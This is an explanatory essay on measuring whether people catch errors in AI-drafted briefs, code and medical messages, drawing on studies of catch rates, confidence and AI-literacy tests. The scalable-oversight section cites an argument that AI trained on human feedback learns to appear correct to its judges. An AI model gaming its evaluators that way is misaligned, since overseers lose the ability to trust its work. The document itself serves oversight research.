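# Testing Whether People Can Catch AI Errors

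## Knowing about AI errors and catching them

AI systems now draft investment memos, program code and replies to patients. A reviewer is a person who checks this output and decides whether to accept, correct or reject it. Reviewers who are formally responsible for catching the system's errors, under a law, a company policy or a training scheme, are usually called overseers. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from a research seminar on human oversight, an overseer's effectiveness depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available means of stepping in work.

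The ability to catch AI errors belongs to the person, so an employer or a certifying body can try to test it. The convenient way is to teach people how AI systems fail and then ask them questions about it. Their answers show what they know, but the evidence so far gives reasons to doubt that this knowledge predicts how many wrong figures they would find in a real document.

### Knowing that, knowing how, and finding the error

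People can know about a type of AI error and still not catch it. For example, a reviewer may know that a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) can cite an article that does not exist, and know to check by looking the article up, but still miss a false citation among forty real ones at the end of a long afternoon.

Psychologists have an older version of this distinction, between declarative knowledge ("knowing that") and procedural knowledge ("knowing how"), which Ackerman uses in *Abilities and skills*, a chapter for the OECD. Writing out a Beethoven sonata from memory shows declarative knowledge of it, but a pianist who can't write down any of it may still have the procedural knowledge to play it competently. An examiner has to hear the pianist play to assess that knowledge. Similarly, New York's licensing exam for barbers includes cutting hair. During the First World War, psychologists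 tried several ways of finding out which recruits knew a trade, including self-report, multiple-choice questions and hands-on tasks. By Ackerman's account, the hands-on tests were the most successful.

A checking procedure that a reviewer can recite is still declarative knowledge, like a recipe. It also matters for testing that a reviewer, unlike a pianist who sits down to play, has to decide when to use the skill. The reviewer must judge whether each draft deserves a closer look, usually with no hint in the draft itself.

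Many people know that AI makes mistakes. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, and 70% said that generative AI errs at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they check results at least some of the time. These are self-reports, and the survey did not observe anyone checking. About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues point out that this trigger misses the errors that are hard to spot.

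Training does not reliably close the gap either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, which included critical evaluation of AI output. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Physicians with clean suggestions averaged 84.9% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, and those with planted errors averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but it did not stop the planted errors from lowering scores. The score is also an indirect measure of catching errors, since only about 70% of participants consulted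 ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

People's sense of having been careful is a poor substitute for testing whether they catch errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an AI coding agent that sometimes delivered code with a defect that the available checks did not reveal. Participants who missed the defect were often highly confident. They knew to test the code and did so, but some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some misread evidence of it on the screen.

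### A brief with the wrong period

Suppose an AI system drafts a one-page brief on a small listed company from its latest Form 10-Q, the quarterly report that US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The company took in $19 million from January to March and $21 million from April to June, but the brief gives second-quarter revenue as $40 million, which is the year-to-date figure for all six months. Anyone who opens the filing can find both the $21 million and the $40 million, because the US *Code of Federal Regulations* requires smaller companies to show the latest quarter separately whenever the report covers more than one quarter.

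The figure is nearly double the true one, but it is a real number from the right filing, so a reviewer who searches the filing for "40" will find it and may mark it correct. If the brief adds that revenue in the same period a year earlier was $36 million, also a six-month total, growth is a believable 11%. Only the column heading shows the error. A reviewer might know that language models confuse reporting periods, and that the remedy is to match the period as well as the number, and still pass the brief.

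Real drafts contain the same kind of error. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample memo on the retailer Home Depot that gives total sales for the quarter as $39.7 billion. The same section lists sales of $52.8 billion for building materials, $51.8 billion for decor and $48.6 billion for hardlines, each larger than the total. Together they add up to $153.2 billion, almost four times the quarter's total, which is about what full-year figures would give.

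Luo and colleagues also measured how often such memos contain errors. They had four AI agents write 1,440 memos on 30 companies, split the memos into 77,272 separate claims and compared each claim with the company's official documents. The documents contradicted fewer than 2% of the claims. But each memo contained some fifty or sixty claims, and between 37% and 41% of memos, depending on the agent, had at least one that was contradicted. If each of *n* claims is independently wrong with probability *p*, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. One agent averaged 50 claims per memo with 1.28% contradicted, for which the formula gives about 47%. The observed share was 41%, probably in part because errors cluster in some memos. A reviewer therefore has to find a rare error in a memo that is almost entirely correct.

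Two people with the same knowledge of AI failures might score equally on a quiz, yet they can handle an AI draft very differently. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-drafted brief. One checks it against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six.

Lijo also ran a small experiment with an AI model as the reviewer. When he told the model that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none. The model's skill was unchanged, and its performance fell entirely because it put in less effort. Lijo notes that the result is not direct evidence about people.

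### The four outcomes of a review

When a reviewer either flags a brief as wrong or accepts it, four things can happen.

| | The brief contains an error | The brief is correct |
|---|---|---|
| **The reviewer flags it** | Catch | False alarm |
| **The reviewer accepts it** | Miss | Correct acceptance |

Two rates summarise the table. The catch rate is the share of flawed briefs that the reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct briefs they flag. If 20 of 100 briefs contain an error, the error rate is 20%. A reviewer who flags 15 of the 20 flawed briefs and 8 of the 80 correct ones has a catch rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 10%.

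A reviewer who rejects everything catches all 20 flawed briefs but also rejects all 80 sound ones, so someone has to go through the whole pile again. A reviewer who accepts everything is right about 80 of the 100 briefs but catches no errors. The catch rate and the percentage of correct decisions can therefore each be misleading on their own. A tester needs both the catch rate and the rate at which sound briefs are rejected to separate sensitivity (how well a reviewer tells flawed work from sound) from response bias (how ready the reviewer is to flag anything).

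Published results often report how many errors were caught but not how often correct material was flagged as wrong. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI review tools. The best single system caught 71 and the worst 30. Litvak acknowledges not measuring false positives, so we can't tell whether the best system was better at distinguishing errors from correct material or just flagged more of everything. Results for people can have the same gap. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites, for comparison, a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. That figure alone doesn't show how often physicians flagged correct material, but it does show that qualified people can miss more errors than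 they catch.

### What a test score is supposed to predict

To fill in the table, the tester needs ground truth, the established correct verdict on each output. The tester can check the revenue figure against the filing. For other outputs, two experts may disagree about whether a draft is wrong, and a reviewer's score then depends on whose verdict the tester adopts.

The score also has to predict performance outside the test. Industrial-organizational psychologists, who study people at work and how employers select them, call this performance the criterion. For a reviewer of financial briefs, the criterion might be the catch rate and false alarm rate over six months of ordinary work. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the field's professional society, describes several flaws a criterion can have. It is deficient if it omits something that matters, for example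 if it counts catches but not false alarms. It is contaminated if something extraneous affects it. In SIOP's example, a supervisor who has seen an employee's high test score rates the employee's decisions more favourably because of it. The test then appears to predict performance because its score influenced the rating.

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a test score. The same quiz can therefore have good evidence for the interpretation "this person knows how language models fail" and none for "this person catches errors". One way to gather evidence for the second interpretation is a criterion validation study, which looks for a statistical relationship between the test and the outcome (ACT, 2017), in this case catching errors.

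Researchers usually express that relationship as a correlation coefficient, *r*. They convert each score to its distance above or below the average, measured in standard deviations (the typical spread of the scores), multiply each person's test value by their criterion value, and average the products. The result lies between −1 and 1. An *r* of 1 means the points fall on a rising straight line, 0 means there is no linear relationship, and a negative *r* means people with higher test scores tend to do worse on the job. Values between 0 and 1 are easy to overrate. If both sets of scores follow the usual bell curve, an *r* of 0.3 means about 60% of the people in the top half on the test are also in the top half on the job, compared with 50% by chance. An *r* of 0.5 raises this to 67%.

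Reliability is the consistency of a person's scores when they retake the test or answer different items. A test made of a single flawed brief is very unreliable, because one lucky glance at the column heading decides the result. A reliable test can still have the wrong content. A vocabulary test, for example, may rank people in the same order every time without measuring how well they check for errors.

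Reviewers can take three kinds of test. In a knowledge test, they answer scored questions about facts and principles, such as which mistakes language models tend to make with interim financial reports. In a situational judgment test, they read about a work situation, such as a revenue figure that seems high with ten minutes left before the deadline, and pick the best response or the one they would choose. In a work-sample test, they receive the brief and the filing, and someone scores what they find. An employer can print a score from any of these tests on a certificate, but the tests may not equally support the claim "this person catches errors". The work-sample test has a clear initial advantage because reviewers must actually catch errors, but people who know they are being tested may look harder than they do on an ordinary working day.

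### When the AI is better at the task than the reviewer

The revenue example is easy to check, because any patient reader with the filing can establish the truth. Scalable oversight concerns harder cases. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. The term also covers proposed solutions, which often give the supervisor help from other AI. In an early experiment, Anthropic's researchers let people answer difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. People using the assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people unaided.

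*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the human's role in more elaborate proposals. In debate, AI agents argue for and against a claim, and a person judges the arguments without having to do the underlying task. Recursive reward modelling uses a hierarchy of reward models, which are AI systems trained to score other systems' work. Each level supervises the one below, and the hierarchy ultimately depends on human judgment. Both schemes should make the human's decision easier, but a person still has to make it. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI developer using such a protocol in production.

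*Confirmation bias* (2025) identifies a potential "dependency trap" in which people most want AI's help where expert judgment is scarce or unreliable, but need that same judgment to know whether the help is sound. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that an AI system trained on systematically flawed human supervision will make systematic errors, and that later human reviewers are unlikely to catch them because training on human feedback rewards work for appearing correct to the people who judge it.

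## Deciding what counts as catching an error

Before reporting a catch rate, a tester must decide what a reviewer has to do for an error to count as caught. Three reviewers might respond differently to the brief that gives $40 million, a six-month total, as second-quarter revenue. One writes "revenue seems high" in the margin and approves the brief. Another circles the figure and sends the brief back. A third opens the filing and changes the figure to $21 million. All three noticed something, but the first reviewer's client still receives the wrong number.

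### The steps of a review

Catching an error takes several steps, and a reviewer can fail at any of them. For the revenue figure, the reviewer has to:

1. Suspect that the figure could be wrong, or decide to check it regardless.
2. Choose a check that could expose the error. Comparing the column heading with the period in the brief would do so, but searching the filing for "40" would not.
3. Obtain the evidence, by opening the filing at the right table.
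4. Read the evidence correctly, which here means noticing that the column covers six months.
5. Act on it, by correcting the brief, sending it back or refusing to approve it.

A reviewer who chooses a useless check and one who misreads the result of a good one can both approve the same wrong brief. An employer who sees only that the brief was approved can't tell whether to teach reviewers to choose better checks or to read the results more carefully.

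A person can compare AI results with other sources routinely, without suspecting an error. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 25% of the people who gave a usable answer about checking said they make such comparisons. People may do more demanding checks only after they doubt a result. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) had ten programmers think aloud while judging AI-written assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a function's result. In 18 of the 29 cases where the programmers judged an assertion to be wrong, they worked through an example that would make it fail, and in 14 of those 18 they did so to confirm an opinion they had already formed. A programmer who sees nothing odd on the first reading may never work through an example that would show the fault.

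People also don't always check an AI's work when they have doubts about it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology firm supervise an AI agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Three voiced concerns about how the agent was working but decided not to look further. One of them noticed that the agent was not on the official website, which the participant said "kinda defeats the point", but trusted it anyway.

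### Where 71 reviews of faulty code ended

Dissanayake and colleagues studied 36 programmers working with a coding agent and recorded how far each review got. Each participant completed six short Python tasks. In two, the agent wrote correct code, and in two it wrote code that visibly failed a set of automatic checks. In the other two, it wrote code with a silent defect, meaning the code was wrong but passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could also read the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent.

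One silent-defect task had no usable result, which left 71 attempts. The researchers reviewed participants' messages, test runs and edits to determine where each attempt ended.

| Step | Attempts that got this far | Attempts that stopped here |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | 6 relied on the automatic checks alone |
| Did some checking of their own | 65 | 23 made only generic checks |
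| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 | 5 examined a risk unrelated to the defect |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 5 did not see what the evidence meant |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 4 did not manage to fix it |
| Fixed the defect | 26 | |

Two of the 65 attempts are missing from the later rows because the participants fixed the defect without a targeted test, at least one of them by reading the code. In total, participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). Laziness explains few of the 43 failures, since only six involved no extra checking. Another 23, more than half, ended with a generic check, such as rerunning the task's example or asking the agent to "check" its solution.

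One of the defects shows why such checks fail. The task was to add up each member's charges. Approved charges count towards the total, refunds reduce it and cancelled charges have no effect. The agent's code treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them. With made-up amounts, three possible tests give these results:

| Entries in the test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
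| A $50 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a cancelled $20 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a $50 refund | $0 | $50 |

A check can expose an error only if its result would be different without the error. The $50 charge gives the same total with or without the defect, so a participant learns nothing about refunds from that test. The cancellation test shows more thought because it checks a real requirement of the task, but it can't expose this defect either. Only someone who asks what should happen to a refund will think of the third test.

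In an interview, one participant described this kind of reasoning on a task to merge duplicate tags regardless of capital letters. The participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capitalization, and when they tested it themselves, the code failed. Other participants took the passing checks as proof that the code was correct. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 working developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and list treating test results as guarantees of correct code among the developers' shortcuts.

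The 39% average comes from these six defects and is weak evidence of how well programmers catch errors in general. Participants fixed the easiest, the refund defect, in 9 of 12 attempts. The hardest was in a timetable program that should merge overlapping classes but also merged classes that ran back to back, and participants fixed it in only 1 of 12 attempts. A tester could produce almost any average by choosing more easy defects or more hard ones. The researchers also planted the defects in short functions, whereas a developer at work may face thousands of lines of unfamiliar code and errors that nobody designed to be findable.

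### Confidence, skill and recent failures

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 attempts that left the defect in place. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when participants fixed the defect and 4.12 when they did not, a gap far too small to identify the bad reviews. In Kaufman and Murali's larger experiment, with 86 programmers, confidence also averaged about 4 out of 5, whether the assertion was right or wrong and whether or not the programmer had judged it correctly.

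Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But people who generally rated themselves highly did not spend longer or run more tests than people who rated themselves low, so an employer could not use the ratings to choose between two candidates. Time spent on a task was a better sign of whether someone had fixed the defect. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 on those where they didn't, although some of the difference is presumably time spent on the repair.

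People with more Python skill fixed a larger share of their silent defects. The six self-described beginners fixed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, and people who often delegated long tasks to AI did no better than people who rarely did. If this holds up, an employer hiring someone to review AI-written code should ask about programming skill before experience with AI.

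This result may not hold up, because the groups at either end were tiny. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience, Python expertise or use of language models predicted how accurately their participants judged assertions. The results may differ because Dissanayake and colleagues let people run and repair code, which gives programmers more ways to use their skill than a survey question about whether a line of code is right.

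The previous task may also affect whether participants catch an error. When a silent defect came directly after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 attempts. When they had completed one correct task in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. A failure seems to make people more careful, and a single success seems to be enough to relax them again. However, the second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

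Participants also fixed more silent defects in the second round of three tasks (51%) than in the first (28%). Between the rounds, they saw how their solutions had done. One participant who had failed a task without knowing it said this made them think there might be a trap in the questions. Participants did some extra checking in about 92% of attempts in both rounds, but the share of attempts in which they recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. Practice could explain part of the improvement. This implies that the same person can get quite different scores depending on where the flawed items fall in a test and what feedback comes before them.

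### Disagreeing with the AI without changing the answer

In the coding study, people who recognised a defect nearly always tried to repair it. In other tasks, people may notice an error and do nothing visible about it. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested this with an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored twelve videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and its reasons, rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had planted errors by moving some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned participants that the AI could be wrong but did not tell them that errors had been planted.

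The analysis compares 26 planted errors with 80 AI scores that the researchers considered correct. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and gave the same low ratings to 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. They caught undeserved praise a little more often than undeserved criticism (51% versus 40%).

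The result is different if the tester counts revisions instead. Experts revised their own score in 21% of the cases where the AI's score was a planted error and in 17% of the cases where it was correct, so by this measure they could hardly tell errors from correct scores. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their own rating.

But the experts may have been right to leave their ratings alone. They had scored the videos before seeing the AI's ratings, so an expert who gave a video a 4, saw the AI give it a 1 and kept the 4 had rejected the error completely. If a school instead publishes the AI's score unless a teacher overrides it, a teacher who privately disagrees but does nothing lets the error through. Whether doing nothing counts as catching the error therefore depends on whose answer stands by default.

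The 44% catch rate also depends on what counted as an error. One researcher set the ground truth after reading the experts' scores and the AI's comments, and the experts' own blind scores agreed only moderately. The researchers altered 34 scores to plant errors, then dropped 8 because the changes did not make valid errors, for instance where the experts had reached no clear consensus. They also left out six unaltered scores that were well off the ground truth, so the catch rate covers only planted errors. However, the experts separated planted errors from correct scores about equally well under all five rules the researchers tried for setting the ground truth. The exact catch rate is less reliable than the finding that agreement ratings and revisions can give very different results.

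### Choosing the event to score

In the 71 coding attempts, the success rate depends heavily on what counts as catching an error. It is 92% if any extra checking counts, 49% if participants had to produce evidence that could reveal the defect, and 39% if they had to fix it. A tester can choose from at least five events to count as a catch, and each suits a different purpose.

| Event that earns the catch | What the reviewer does with the $40 million brief | A job it suits |
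|---|---|---|
| Flag | Marks the brief as wrong | Screening, where a colleague examines everything flagged |
| Locate | Marks the revenue figure | Reviewing work that its author will repair |
| Explain | Writes that the figure covers six months, not three | Auditing, or tracing why a system keeps making an error |
| Correct | Changes the figure to $21 million | Sending out the final version, with nobody checking afterwards |
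| Escalate | Holds the brief and asks someone who can settle the matter | Reviewing without the authority or knowledge to decide |

A flag is the easiest event to score, and it gives a clear catch rate and false alarm rate. In their main experiment, Kaufman and Murali asked programmers whether each assertion was right. The programmers correctly rejected 49% of the wrong assertions and wrongly rejected 26% of the right ones. Tossing a coin would reject about half of each, so the programmers did better than chance only on the right assertions.

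A reviewer who flags an item for the wrong reason can still get credit for catching an error. In a memo with fifty claims, someone who objects to a correct profit margin gets credit for catching the wrong revenue figure three paragraphs later. The problem is smaller when each item contains a single claim, as the assertions did, and it disappears if the reviewer has to mark where the error is.

Asking people where the error is tells them that there is one. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) tested a display that helps people follow what a coding agent has done, using multiple-choice questions about the agent's steps, the location of errors and their causes. Participants answered 95% of the questions correctly with the display and 76% with the agent's ordinary log. That is a fair way to compare two displays, but the scores would overstate how well people catch errors on their own. To test whether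 reviewers notice an error at all, a tester has to give them the whole output, sometimes a correct one, and let them decide whether to mark anything.

Some errors are omissions, which have no location in the text. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and other healthcare, observes that omissions may be particularly hard to identify because the clinician has to recognise what is absent. If a note leaves out a patient's allergy, there is no phrase to circle, so the answer form needs a place to report missing information.

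Asking reviewers to explain their verdicts shows whether they understood the fault. In their later studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants whether the agent's answer was correct and then "Why or why not?" People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, although the fault lay in how it had carried out a step. Their verdicts alone would not have revealed this reasoning. However, someone has to grade the explanations, and a reviewer who finds errors well but writes badly may lose marks for writing that wouldn't matter on the job.

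When people send the work out themselves, a test should score the version they send. The study by Biro and colleagues of AI-drafted messages to patients, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, used this standard. Twenty primary care physicians each received 18 drafts, four of which contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed the errors before the messages were "sent". Only one physician corrected all four drafts. A physician who was uneasy about a draft but sent it unchanged rightly got no credit, because the patient reads only the final message.

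However, scoring by correction mixes the ability to find an error with the ability to do the work. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, one of the web agent's tasks was to work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. Scoring flags would give three catches out of six, while scoring corrections would give none. Six attempts are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the two scores can differ widely on natural errors. Noticing would have been enough if the participants could have declined to buy the passes until they knew the price.

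In another study, the same researchers let participants answer "Yes", "No" or "Insufficient information to confirm" when asked whether the agent was right. They had planned to accept only the first two as correct answers, but during the study they realised that the third was valid for several tasks, and they decided which tasks those were before analysing the results. A tester who gives credit for escalation likewise needs to decide for every item whether escalating is a valid answer, preferably before anyone takes the test. Otherwise a reviewer can get a perfect catch rate by referring everything upwards. Needless referrals therefore have to count as false alarms, just as damaging a correct draft does when the tester scores corrections.

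## Knowledge tests and self-ratings

A quiz about AI is much easier to prepare than a set of flawed outputs because it needs only questions and an answer key, and asking people to rate themselves is easier still. Both are usually presented as measures of "AI literacy", a broad term for understanding AI, using it and judging its output. A 2024 review by Lintner, cited in Verí's *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), found 16 AI-literacy scales, 13 of which relied on self-ratings.

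Researchers call the other three "performance-based", which in this field means that the questions have right answers. Test-takers answer them, usually by multiple choice, and do not have to review any AI work.

### Building and scoring a quiz

Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (*GLAT*, 2024) built the Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test around 25 concepts drawn from 19 documents, including journal articles and material from AI companies. They wrote a multiple-choice question for each concept, with one right answer and three wrong ones that reflect common misconceptions.

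Jin and colleagues then gave the questions to 200 university students and calculated each question's difficulty (the share of people who answer correctly) and discrimination (how strongly a right answer is associated with a high score on the whole test). They dropped the five questions with a discrimination below 0.3, which left 20.

Discrimination matters when a test is meant to rank people, because a question that strong and weak students get right equally often doesn't help separate them. It is less clearly necessary for a certificate. If every candidate knows that AI systems invent citations, a question about this has no discrimination, but the certifying body may still want to confirm that each candidate knows it.

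The students' answers also show that people can know the right precaution without knowing how the system works. About 72% chose to check an AI summary of a research paper against the paper itself. Only 27% correctly answered that a language model generates text by predicting the next word, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Some testers correct for guessing. *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025), a later study that used GLAT, applies such a correction, for which the standard formula is

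corrected score = *R* − *W* / (*C* − 1)

where *R* is the number of right answers, *W* the number of wrong ones and *C* the number of options per question. Someone with 14 right and 6 wrong answers on GLAT gets 14 − 6/3 = 12. Someone who guesses throughout can expect 5 right and 15 wrong, which comes to zero. If everyone answers every question, the correction leaves the ranking unchanged. It only changes the order when some people skip questions and others guess.

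### A question about the $40 million brief

A tester could turn the brief with the wrong period into a question like this:

*An AI system has drafted a brief from a company's Form 10-Q for April to June. The brief gives second-quarter revenue as $40 million. Which check is most likely to show whether the figure is right?*

- A. Search the filing for "40" and confirm that the number appears.
- B. Find revenue in the income statement and read the column for the three months ended June 30.
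- C. Ask the AI system to confirm the figure and say where it came from.
- D. Ask a second AI system to summarise the filing and compare the two figures.

The answer is B. A reviewer might realistically try any of the other options. A search for "40" finds the six-month total. The first AI system may confirm the figure and point to a real table, and a second system may confuse the periods in the same way.

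A right answer shows that the person can recognise a good check among four options, which is a small part of a review. The question identifies the suspect figure and lists the possible checks, and the person does not have to open the filing, read the column correctly or act on the result.

Some correct answers are lucky guesses. If a share *k* of people know the answer and the rest guess at random among four options, the share who answer correctly is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. So if 70% answer correctly, only 60% know the answer.

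The tester could remove the options and ask, "How would you check this figure?" Candidates would then have to come up with the column heading themselves, and guessing would rarely work. But someone would have to grade the answers, and the question would still point to the suspicious figure.

The quiz may be better at identifying people who are likely to miss this error than people who will catch it. Someone who wrongly answers that searching for "40" is the best check will probably do that, find the number and approve the brief. But an experienced accountant who gives the same answer may still catch the error by reading the column headings out of habit.

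### GLAT, AICOS and the Klein-Avraham scale

In *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), Markus, Carolus and Wienrich built a longer test, the AI Competency Objective Scale (AICOS). They collected 282 questions, mainly from earlier tests and online courses, and cut them to 107, then to 51. In 2026 they published a 12-question version, AICOS-S.

Test developers usually report reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people who do well on some questions also tend to do well on the others. For a test with *k* questions,

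α = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the questions / variance of the total score)

Alpha comes from a single sitting, so it doesn't show whether people would get the same score next month.

| Test | Questions | Alpha | Validation sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLAT | 20 | 0.80 | 355 university students |
| AICOS | 51 | 0.83 | 514 German-speaking adults |
| AICOS-S | 12 | 0.71 | 2,131 German-speaking adults |

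These values are respectable, but chance can still put people near a cut score on the wrong side of it. The typical error in one person's score is the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by √(1 − α). On AICOS the standard deviation was about 7.5 points, so the typical error is about 3 points out of 51. If the cut score were 30, many people with a true level of 28 or 32 would be misclassified.

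AICOS-S has population norms. According to Verí, the median score is 8 out of 12, and scores of 4 and 11 mark roughly the bottom and top 15% of German-speaking adults. An employer can use these norms to compare someone with other people, but not to determine how much knowledge is enough to review a financial brief.

GLAT is most precise for students who score somewhat below average and less precise for high scorers. An employer could use it to find people who need basic teaching, but it would be a poor way to choose between two strong candidates.

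Klein-Avraham, Ston and colleagues took a more theoretical approach in *Measuring different types and domains of AI knowledge*. They validated their 26-question scale with 800 internet-using adults in Israel. It covers content, procedural and epistemic knowledge in each of three domains: technology, the user and society. Epistemic knowledge, which seems closest to what a reviewer needs, concerns how to interpret an AI system's output and how far that output can support a claim.

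People with more epistemic knowledge trusted generative AI less, according to Verí. Lower trust alone wouldn't make them better reviewers, because it could raise the false alarm rate along with the catch rate.

There is little evidence that these tests predict anything outside themselves. Markus and colleagues report two kinds of evidence for AICOS: people with a computer science background scored higher, and scores correlated .42 with a follow-up quiz of five multiple-choice questions that required technical knowledge. The correlation shows only that one quiz predicts another. Markus and colleagues warn that knowledge often has only a weak relationship with behaviour, and they suggest adding practical tasks.

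Questions about AI also go out of date. Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, used an older test in a US Navy training programme and found questions that treated understanding irony and proving mathematical theorems as human strengths. They dropped 17 of the test's 30 questions as outdated, esoteric or off topic. GLAT has the same problem. One of its questions asks whether a language model is unlikely to summarise the latest market trends accurately in real time, and the official answer is yes, because the model's training data may be old. Someone who uses a chatbot that searches the web has good reason to disagree, but would lose a mark for doing so.

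Jargon can distort scores too. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, object that some GLAT questions concern tokens (the pieces into which a model divides text) and retrieval-augmented generation (supplying a model with relevant documents before it answers). A teacher who gets these questions wrong may just not know the terms. An accountant who has never heard of a token may also get them wrong, even if she reads every column heading.

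### Asking people how good they are

Self-rating scales ask people to judge their own ability. The short version of the Meta AI Literacy Scale (*MAILS*; Koch, Carolus and colleagues, 2024) has ten statements that people rate from 0 to 10. One is about how well they can assess the advantages and disadvantages of using an AI. The statements have no right answers, and the score is the average of the ratings.

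Self-ratings can be useful if an employer wants to know how confident people feel, but they were a poor substitute for a test in the three studies that Verí pooled. The correlation between self-rated and tested AI literacy was .21 among 120 people, .04 among 514 and .05 among 2,131. Verí converted each correlation to a scale on which its uncertainty depends only on sample size, averaged the results with more weight for larger studies, and converted the average back to get a pooled correlation of .055. If both scores follow the usual bell curve, about 52% of the people in the top half on self-ratings would also be in the top half on the test, compared with 50% by chance.

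The 95% confidence interval runs from −.047 to .156, so the data are compatible with no relationship. The interval is wide for 2,765 people because Verí used a method that estimates uncertainty from how much results vary between studies, and three studies give little information about that. A more common method gives an interval of .018 to .092, which excludes zero. Even .156, the highest of these values, would be far too low for choosing reviewers.

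The largest study reports a correlation of .05 with a *p*-value of .11, but with 2,131 people the *p*-value should be about .02. This discrepancy is unresolved. The researchers may have calculated the correlation from fewer people, since a sample of about 1,000 would fit the reported numbers. Although this study carries 77% of the weight in Verí's calculation, using the smaller sample would raise the pooled correlation only to about .06.

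A more serious weakness is that all three studies come from one research programme, used versions of the same self-rating scale and tested German-speaking adults. If that scale measures general enthusiasm for AI, for example, that would lower the correlations in all three studies. Unreliable scores can also lower a correlation, but they don't explain much here. A standard correction for unreliability raises the correlation only from .04 to .05 for the 514 adults who took AICOS.

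In another setting, people judged their own knowledge rather well. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, to rate their knowledge before a 15-question exam. Self-assessed and tested knowledge correlated .71 for machine learning and .60 for language models. By the same bell-curve calculation, a correlation of .71 means that about 75% of the people in the top half on self-ratings would also be in the top half on the exam.

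The difference probably comes from what people were rating. Engineering students take courses in machine learning, and those who have never taken one know they haven't. People find it much harder to judge how well they can "assess" AI, because few have ever had their assessments marked. Catching errors is more like assessing AI in this respect, since a reviewer who misses an error often never hears about it. The Texas students also had little reason to exaggerate, unlike candidates for a reviewing job.

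Results for teachers in Taiwan were closer to those for the German-speaking adults. Zhang and colleagues gave 288 serving and trainee teachers a self-rating scale and a multiple-choice test based on the same framework. Many test questions described classroom situations. One asked which task called for a high chatbot "temperature", a setting that makes output more varied. The correct answer was brainstorming new character designs for a video game. Twelve correlations between parts of the self-rating scale and parts of the test ranged from .07 to .24. Teachers' ratings of their ability to evaluate AI correlated only .10 with their scores on the part of the test about evaluating what AI can do.

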